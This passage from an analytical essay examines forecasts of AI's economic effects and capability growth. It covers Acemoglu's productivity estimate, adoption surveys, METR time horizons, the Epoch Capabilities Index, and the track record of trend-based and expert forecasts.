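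Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this dependence on practical use as a basic difference from AI 2027, in which superintelligence emerges in a lab in relative isolation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their forecast. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that it was "strange" for interest in the essay to surge after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They point out that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, described the technology of 2026 very accurately but mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded.

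They also dismiss the best-known statistic about rapid adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Early users tried it out of curiosity, and a year later the number had apparently grown only to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users ran one on a given day. But user growth later picked up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Access to AI has clearly spread much faster than electric motors did, so the case for slow effects now depends on how much people do with it.

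### Acemoglu's ten-year ceiling

The best-known numerical forecast of small effects comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024. In the published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements across an economy:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu combined an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks with another that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those. The product is 4.6 percent. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two experiments, in which AI made workers about 14 and 40 percent more productive, and got 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The forecast is then

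0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years. The first draft had 0.71 percent, which Acemoglu reduced to less than 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and has no objective measure. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen stresses that this is the total for the decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. Cowen would have found an extra 0.71 percentage points every year plausible.

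The multiplication is simple, and the result is only as good as the inputs, which describe AI as researchers found it in about 2023:

| Tasks AI could help with | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 30% | 15% |

Acemoglu's own inputs are in the first row. The last row amounts to 1.4 percent a year, which would be a historic boom but is still far below the 20 to 30 percent in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Hulten's theorem also becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. The forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that the larger fault is that he presents the figure as AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, such as faster scientific research.

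Data on AI use already cast some doubt on the forecast. The Economist reports that American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in 5.7 percent of their work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. A review of workplace studies found that using it raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent on average. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 0.9 to 1.7 percent in labour productivity, or about 0.5 to 0.9 percent in total factor productivity after allowing for labour's share of costs. By this arithmetic, AI had already produced roughly the gain that Acemoglu's model allows over a decade.

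That estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. Executives report much smaller effects. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article, summarises a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted around the end of 2025. Eighty-nine percent said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29 percent. Executives may miss small savings of time spread over many employees, so the true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

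### How many firms use AI?

American adoption figures for late 2025 range from 10 to 78 percent, because they measure different things:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
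| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

The first three rows come from a Census Bureau survey, the next two from a survey of individuals, and the last from a survey of senior executives. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, says firm size probably explains a considerable share of the gap between the Census and executive figures. Most American firms are tiny, but large firms employ most workers and adopt AI more often. But size leaves much of the gap unexplained. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's data by employment and gets 32 percent, still less than half the executives' figure. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the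 questions are worded and who answers them.

The wording of a survey question affects how much adoption it measures. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the think tank Economic Innovation Group. In November the bureau began asking about "any business function", and measured adoption was 17.3 percent. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp, which sells software that tracks company spending, considers the new question better because a software company could hardly tell whether the old one covered its work. But joining the two series would show adoption nearly doubling in two months, mainly because the question changed.

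That same autumn, some data also wrongly suggested that AI adoption was stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of employees at firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point, to 11 percent, and that AI use in one survey of workers had dropped from 46 to 37 percent between June and September. But the November round of the survey of individuals then showed the fastest quarterly growth in work use since the survey began in 2024.

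AI adoption has grown steadily but fairly slowly since the new question was introduced. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of firms used AI in early May 2026, with 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail. The increase since December came from firms with at least 20 employees. By about August the national figure was 22 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that even among the largest firms, only a little more than a third reported using AI that month.

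Most firms that use AI do so in a limited way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of adopters use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Among small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 percent used AI in August 2026, up from 56 percent in 2024, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Full integration is rare even though these owners are much keener on AI than most. The Census figure for AI use among the smallest firms is about 20 percent.

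### More code, few more releases

At larger companies, the use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) is growing faster than the reported benefit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Either an early J-curve or wasted spending could produce this pattern.

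Software gives a more precise picture because researchers can count both the work and the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an article from MIT Sloan in September 2026. A simple formula shows how a bottleneck could produce such a gap. If coding takes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

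1/(1 − f + f/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. The other 64 percent of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it, would take as long as before, so even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The real causes may be different, since programmers may also be writing more code that nobody needs.

The effect on young workers has come faster. "Canaries in the Coal Mine", by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records to study them. Its August 2026 update found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so this large effect is confined to one group.

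AI may not be the whole cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates after 2022 hurt many of the firms that employ young programmers. The study compares workers in different jobs within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all of a firm's employees equally. But a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring beginners first, and the comparison wouldn't fully remove that effect. If the gap persists after technology hiring recovers, AI will be a more convincing explanation. In the survey of 6,000 executives, more than 90 percent said AI had not changed employment at their firm.

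A technology that spreads slowly can still have a large effect on one group. Narayanan says the internet devastated some professions but helped people in most others, and that it had only a small effect on overall productivity.

### Did AI raise American productivity in 2025?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the economy was entering the upward part of the J-curve, which he called a "harvest phase". The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. This implied that each worker had produced more than previously thought. He calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He added that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

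The Economist put the figure at 1.9 percent later that month, slightly below the long-run average of about 2 percent. New data may account for much of the difference. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters estimated fourth-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.7 percent, but the official estimate was later 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. If he measured productivity from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, the lower growth estimate alone would reduce his figure by about 0.6 points.

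Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. The economist Jason Furman estimates that about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment. Building a data centre raises output even if nobody later uses it to work more productively. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying productivity gains close to zero once they excluded such investment. Tighter immigration policy also reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low, which raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual.

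The best evidence for an effect comes from the industries that use AI most. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He accepts that firms made their earlier job cuts because they had overhired during the pandemic, but he thinks AI explains why the cuts continued during a boom.

The Economist estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year, multiplying the 1.6-point increase in the share of work hours involving AI by the 15 to 30 percent gain. An effect of that size is plausible but too small to detect in one year of national data. Brynjolfsson's own laboratory, which runs the Transformation Tracker, still rated labour productivity growth as neutral in July 2026.

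### Which forecasts can anyone check?

Theories of slow diffusion have produced few dated predictions. The most useful so far come from firms' answers to the Census Bureau, which also asks whether they expect to use AI within six months.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' plans: about 9% will use AI (old question) | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| Firms' plans: 22% will use AI (new question) | May to July 2026 | 19.8% in early May, 22% by about August |
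| Narayanan and Kapoor: the world will be "pretty much like" 2025 | 2027 | Open, with no agreed measure |
| Executives: AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Acemoglu: AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% | About 2034 | Open |

Firms' plans have been accurate to within a few months, although six months is a short time and adoption was already rising. The executives' forecast will be a harder test because they expect much larger effects over the next three years than they saw in the last three. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent. Sixty percent of all the executives expect no effect at their own firm, so the average comes entirely from a minority with high expectations.

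Acemoglu's forecast is specific, but it will be very hard to confirm from national statistics. He predicts that AI will add 0.07 percent a year to total factor productivity, which often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Economists would notice within the decade if AI added a full point every year, but they would struggle to tell a ten-year gain of 0.66 percent from one of 2 percent.

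Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political and institutional choices. This position is coherent, but it leaves their "over decades" forecast without a threshold that could prove it wrong. Their claim about 2027 is bolder, but to test it, someone would have to choose statistics before that year ends.

### Could better AI remove the bottlenecks?

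These forecasts give little weight to news about AI models because they treat the obstacles to using AI as fixed, but some of those obstacles consist of work that AI could learn to do. In the software example, suppose AI became as good at testing and reviewing code as it is at writing it, so that the share of work it speeds up rose from 36 to 80 percent. Releases would then double instead of rising by 30 percent, even if AI worked no faster. Acemoglu's share of affected tasks would rise for the same reason. Both shares may therefore change as quickly as AI does, even though they look like structural indicators.

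Better AI could also make reorganisation easier. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for an old building to wear out, but a new company can start with AI agents and few employees, then take customers from firms that are slower to change. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of "power users" who already automate whole processes and finish in hours what used to take weeks. But his laboratory built its indicators to avoid relying on anecdotes like these, and nobody has shown how common such users are.

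Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so even an AI that improved its own design could not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are obvious. A better model would not lead a legislature to fund a replacement, nor would it settle who is liable when an automated system makes a mistake. Radiology shows how strong such limits can be. Forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified skill.

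The reply is strong for hospitals and aviation, but weaker for software, marketing or bookkeeping, where few laws restrict adoption and a customer can switch supplier in a day. A single forecast of slow adoption may therefore hide large differences between sectors. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Economists have only a handful of general-purpose technologies to compare AI with, and none of those could do the work of redesigning a firm. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes come mostly from different beliefs about the history of technology and only partly from technical disagreement about AI.

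Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. This limits how much news they can ignore, because a breakthrough in self-improvement would reach the public as the type of announcement they advise readers to disregard. They are also planning an early-warning system for when AI agents cross capability thresholds for large real-world effects, and accept that crossing them would strain their theory further. In software, where outside obstacles are weakest, an early sign of this strain would be releases and downloads catching up with the growth in code.

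## Trend extrapolation and its record on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor advise people to ignore most news about AI models, but anyone who extrapolates a trend has to follow that news, because each new measurement changes the projection. Researchers have tested extrapolation on dozens of older technologies, but its record on AI covers only a few years.

### Did old technology forecasts come true?

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020. The predictions dated from 1991 to 2000 and came from five sources, including a magazine article, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a system that had at least passed its tests, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors,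 command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues (2013) that found a much lower success rate. In that study, about 38 percent of forecasts of up to ten years came true, and only 14 percent of longer ones did. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the stated year, so a 20-year forecast had a margin of six years either way. Kott and Perconti gave full credit to a technology that had arrived long before 2020. They also left out vague predictions and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to forecasts of AGI's arrival, because those predict a date.

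Albright (2002) evaluated forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 percent were correct in computing and communications, but fewer than half were correct in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to forecasters having a trend to extend, since computers were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967.

Fye and colleagues used data that their co-author Carie Mullins had described in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other attributes, and that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinions did. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend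 to be*. In that study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether method, horizon or subject affected their accuracy. Muehlhauser found the results difficult to learn from, and thought the earlier studies, including Kott and Perconti's, had many of the same limitations.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they took only the six most recent years of costs up to that date, extended the average rate of change up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts in total.

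The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of the random yearly change in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With m at 5, the typical error rises from 1.1K one year ahead to 5.5K after ten years and 10K after twenty. With m at 16, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7K. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error, and Farmer and Lafond had to include this effect in their model to match the data.

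Their forecast for solar panel prices shows how wide the uncertainty gets. Prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, to 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their formula puts the median price for 2030 at about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to $1.13. Even with 33 years of data on an unusually persistent trend, the formula gives a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013.

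Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They could identify those technologies only because they knew the later history. Someone in the 1960s who expected nuclear power to keep getting cheaper would have been badly wrong, and the sample leaves out errors of that kind.

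### Does it help to know the cause?

None of the results above scores structural models separately. Kott and Perconti did not compare methods, Farmer and Lafond tested one trend rule, and New Space Economy's summary of Mullins compares trends with opinions. Tests of Wright's law come closest to doing so. Under this law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles, so a forecaster projects production first and works out the cost from that. The simpler method is to extend the cost trend over time. Researchers call this Moore's law, even when the product isn't a computer chip.

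*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The algebra explains why. If total production Q grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law gives

cost = a × Q^(−b) = a × e^(−bgt)

which is a steady decline over time, just as Moore's law assumes. The two forecasts differ only when the growth of production changes. The same applies to AI. While computing power grows steadily, a model based on computing power will forecast much the same progress as a straight line through past results, so a quiet period can't show which method is better.

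Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested two kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. One kind came from surveys in which experts had given ranges for future costs, and the other from four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, applied from various past years. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and their central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But in five of the six, costs fell faster than both the models and the experts had predicted. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The forecasts covered at most ten years, and according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers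 caution against concluding that models beat experts in general.

Full structural models did worse in the same field. Energy-economy models calculate costs and deployment from assumptions about the whole energy system, and *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most of them overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. They projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year, but the actual fall was about 15 percent. After ten years at those rates, the projected cost would be almost four times the real one. The paper promotes a rival method based on trends, but that is unlikely to account for an error this large. A structural model can do worse than a simple trend if its assumptions about what limits progress are wrong.

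### METR's time horizon, one year on

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by giving it tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, the horizons of leading systems have stayed fairly close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

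The slope depends on which years the line covers. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, objects that forecasters fit such lines to all their data and keep none back for a test. METR did get nearly the same long-run doubling time after expanding its set of tasks by a third, but Saks rightly says this checks the measurements and not the forecast.

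Enough time has passed for a rough test. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, in February 2025. METR's estimate at that time was a doubling about every seven months, or 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend predicts

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

or 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as much. Between the two releases the horizon had doubled every 97 days or so.

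A single starting point could mislead if Claude 3.7 Sonnet happened to lie below the trend. Other starting points change the size of the miss but not its direction:

| Starting point | Horizon | Prediction for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6.6 hours |

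METR's three horizons in the table date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction is too small to account for the prediction's error. Even if the 60 minutes were 20 percent too low and the 12 hours 20 percent too high, the measured horizon would still be about two and a half times the predicted one.

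The error looks smaller when expressed as a date. On the 207-day trend, a 12-hour horizon would have been reached in March 2027, about 13 months later than it actually was. That is a large error for a forecast only a year ahead, but small compared with the decades that separate many AGI forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that the miss was not extraordinary either. They found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically. If AI followed the same pattern, a one-year forecast for something growing as fast as the time horizon would typically be off by a factor of 2.8, and a 95 percent range around 3.2 hours would run from about 25 minutes to 24 hours. The comparison is loose, because their rule describes costs and the time horizon has grown faster than anything in their data. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who gives a doubling time without a wide error range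 is overconfident.

The faster trends fit better. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a doubling time of 131 days gives a time horizon of 6.2 hours, and a doubling time of 89 days gives 14.8 hours. But METR estimated those rates in January 2026, when most of the year's results were known, so they don't count as forecasts. Using more years of history improved forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the older years made the time horizon forecast worse because progress had sped up. A forecaster in early 2025 could see signs of the speedup, but had only about a year of faster progress to judge by.

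Newer measurements don't reliably show how fast the horizon is growing now. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, while the 207-day trend predicts less than four hours. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 percent only on tasks longer than those tested, so the horizon has to be extrapolated.

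### A steadier measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each system's ability, so it can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. The index is less likely to hit a ceiling than METR's measure, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as systems reach top scores on the old ones.

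According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 percent faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year. Extending it from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 gives a growing error:

| System | Released | Prediction at the old pace | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 139 | 142 |
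| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 145 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 153 | 167 |

The new pace has been much more accurate. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, a rise of 15 points a year predicts 166 for GPT-6 Astra, one point below the actual score. Epoch AI estimated the pace from data up to December 2025, so more than half of the period between the two models came after that data ended. A later estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

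Extrapolating the index has worked well since 2024, but extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed the speed-up, which came around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

### Curves that flatten

Some forecasters fit a curve that levels off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted the notable AI systems built each year from 1950 to 2023 and described the running total as a series of S-shaped waves. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

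Each wave has the form

L = A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

where A is the ceiling, M the year of fastest growth and W a number that sets the speed. Well before M, this is almost the same as A × e^((t − M)/W), which is ordinary exponential growth. If A doubles and M moves later by 0.7W, the early part of the curve hardly changes. Early data therefore can't show how high the curve will go. Jin and colleagues' data end just before the turning point they found, when the ceiling is still hard to estimate.

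They also counted systems instead of measuring what the systems could do. The number of notable systems could level off while the systems themselves got better, and Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown up to September 2026. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because faster progress could always be attributed to a fundamental breakthrough.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

A different objection is that extrapolation makes forecasters too pessimistic. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that past trends are often the better guide to progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he thinks they are a poor guide to tasks AI can't do at all or does very badly, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks.

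Erdil gives several examples. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write out rules for it, an assumption that deep learning soon disproved. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time, but did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. Erdil also criticises Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains as an estimate for "LLMs, but better", which ignores the new abilities that ten more years could bring.

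An example shows how a trend can mislead in this way. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem on some test grow 20-fold each year. A score of 0.05 percent becomes 1 percent after a year, then 17, 80 and 99 percent in the following years. A straight line through the first two scores would predict a perfect score in about a century. Extrapolating the odds instead of the score would give the right answer, but only if the test could detect a success rate of 0.05 percent. A system with that success rate would nearly always score zero on a 100-question test, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a series of zeros.

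METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem because its tasks include very short ones that even weak systems can sometimes do. It can't help with abilities its tasks don't cover. Erdil mentions robotics and remote office work as areas that lacked good benchmarks in early 2025.

For such tasks, Erdil proposes starting from the brain, which he estimates performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Developers can already afford both, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and Erdil estimates that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He assumes that they are equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten between their total and evolution's. If developers' cumulative computation grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20 percent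 chance. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, then argues that the real figure should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The calculation depends heavily on its limits. Starting from 10²⁶ lowers the result from 20 percent to 16 percent, while an upper limit of 10⁴⁰ raises it to 30 percent. The 1,000-fold growth used in the calculation is also extrapolated from a trend.

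Erdil is right that forecasters often picture future AI as a better version of the present kind. His examples are weaker evidence against METR's or Epoch AI's trends, because most of them describe AI as it was at the time rather than measure it over several years. He also chose them after seeing how they turned out. Reasoning from the brain has failed too, as when Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010. Erdil cites Kurzweil's date of 2029 as the best-known example of this approach, but that date has not arrived. Erdil shows where extrapolation is likely to fail, but not that his alternative gives accurate dates.

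### What level counts as transformative?

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark doesn't give a date for transformative AI. At 15 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 200 in late 2028, but nobody knows how a system scoring 200 could affect the economy. To get a date, a forecaster has to add a structural assumption about the score that transformation requires.

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach three possible levels. The four-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

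| Horizon required | Doubling every 207 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| One working year | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 130 working years | 2034 | 2030 | 2029 |

At the slowest pace, the choice of level moves the date by six years. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland chose the highest of these levels as the one needed to replace a company's coding staff. METR's data can help a forecaster choose between the paces in the columns, but not between the levels in the rows.

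The length of task a system can handle also depends on the required success rate. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. To complete a week's work with 99 percent reliability, it would need a 50 percent horizon of almost two working years. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a company that can cheaply check and repeat the work, but a hospital would need a higher one.

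AI systems also tend to reach the top of a single benchmark before their abilities reach a level that matters. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best systems getting nearly everything right. The forecaster then has to switch to a new test and decide how close a top score on the old one comes to human-level work. Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability.

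Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AI that can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 relies heavily on this step. As Saks describes it, Aschenbrenner added up the growth in computing power, the gains from better algorithms and an allowance for making models more useful, and expected about five orders of magnitude of progress between 2023 and 2027. He argued that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, so another jump of that size should lead to AI that could do research.

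The trend part of this forecast looks roughly on course. At the rate Alexander and Crox report, effective compute would grow by a little over four orders of magnitude in four years, about what Aschenbrenner expected from computing power and algorithms alone. The analogy is much harder to support, because it relies on one earlier step between two systems that were both far from doing research. Saks expected that properly accounting for the choices behind one of the leading forecasts would make its error range at least 2.3 times as wide, but his own method widened Aschenbrenner's range by a factor of only 1.285. That correction covers statistical choices and can't measure the risk that the analogy is wrong. The structural assumption will have failed if effective compute grows as predicted but AI still can't replace a researcher at the end of 2027.

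## Expert and crowd forecasts and their record on AI

Someone has to judge which level of AI counts as transformative, because no trend determines it. Expert elicitation relies on judgement for the whole forecast and tries to reduce individual error by asking many people. Many of their forecasts of benchmark scores, mostly made one to three years ahead, can now be checked against actual scores, but most of their forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot yet be checked.

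### How to collect and combine judgements

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. It emails people who have published at leading AI venues. It asks some of them for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

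A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its median answer is less likely to come from a change in who replied. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute started one for AI in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes one in which 272 experts rated the risks of AI over three rounds.

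Forecasting tournaments score participants on accuracy. Those who were most accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments or on the public website Good Judgment Open are known as superforecasters. Platforms such as Metaculus keep questions open for years and let users revise their forecasts at any time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that tournaments are poorly suited to long-range risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-range substitutes for the real question are hard to find.

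Combining forecasts helps only with errors that people make separately. If each forecaster's error has variance v, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 71 percent, and adding another thousand people would hardly help. Averaging also can't correct for a cause of progress that every forecaster has overlooked.

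### Forecasts with known results

Forecasters did fairly well in an early tournament on AI. Metaculus users made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. A calibrated forecaster who always answered 82 or 18 percent would score about the same. But many questions were still open, and the only comparison was with an uninformed forecaster, who would score 0.25.

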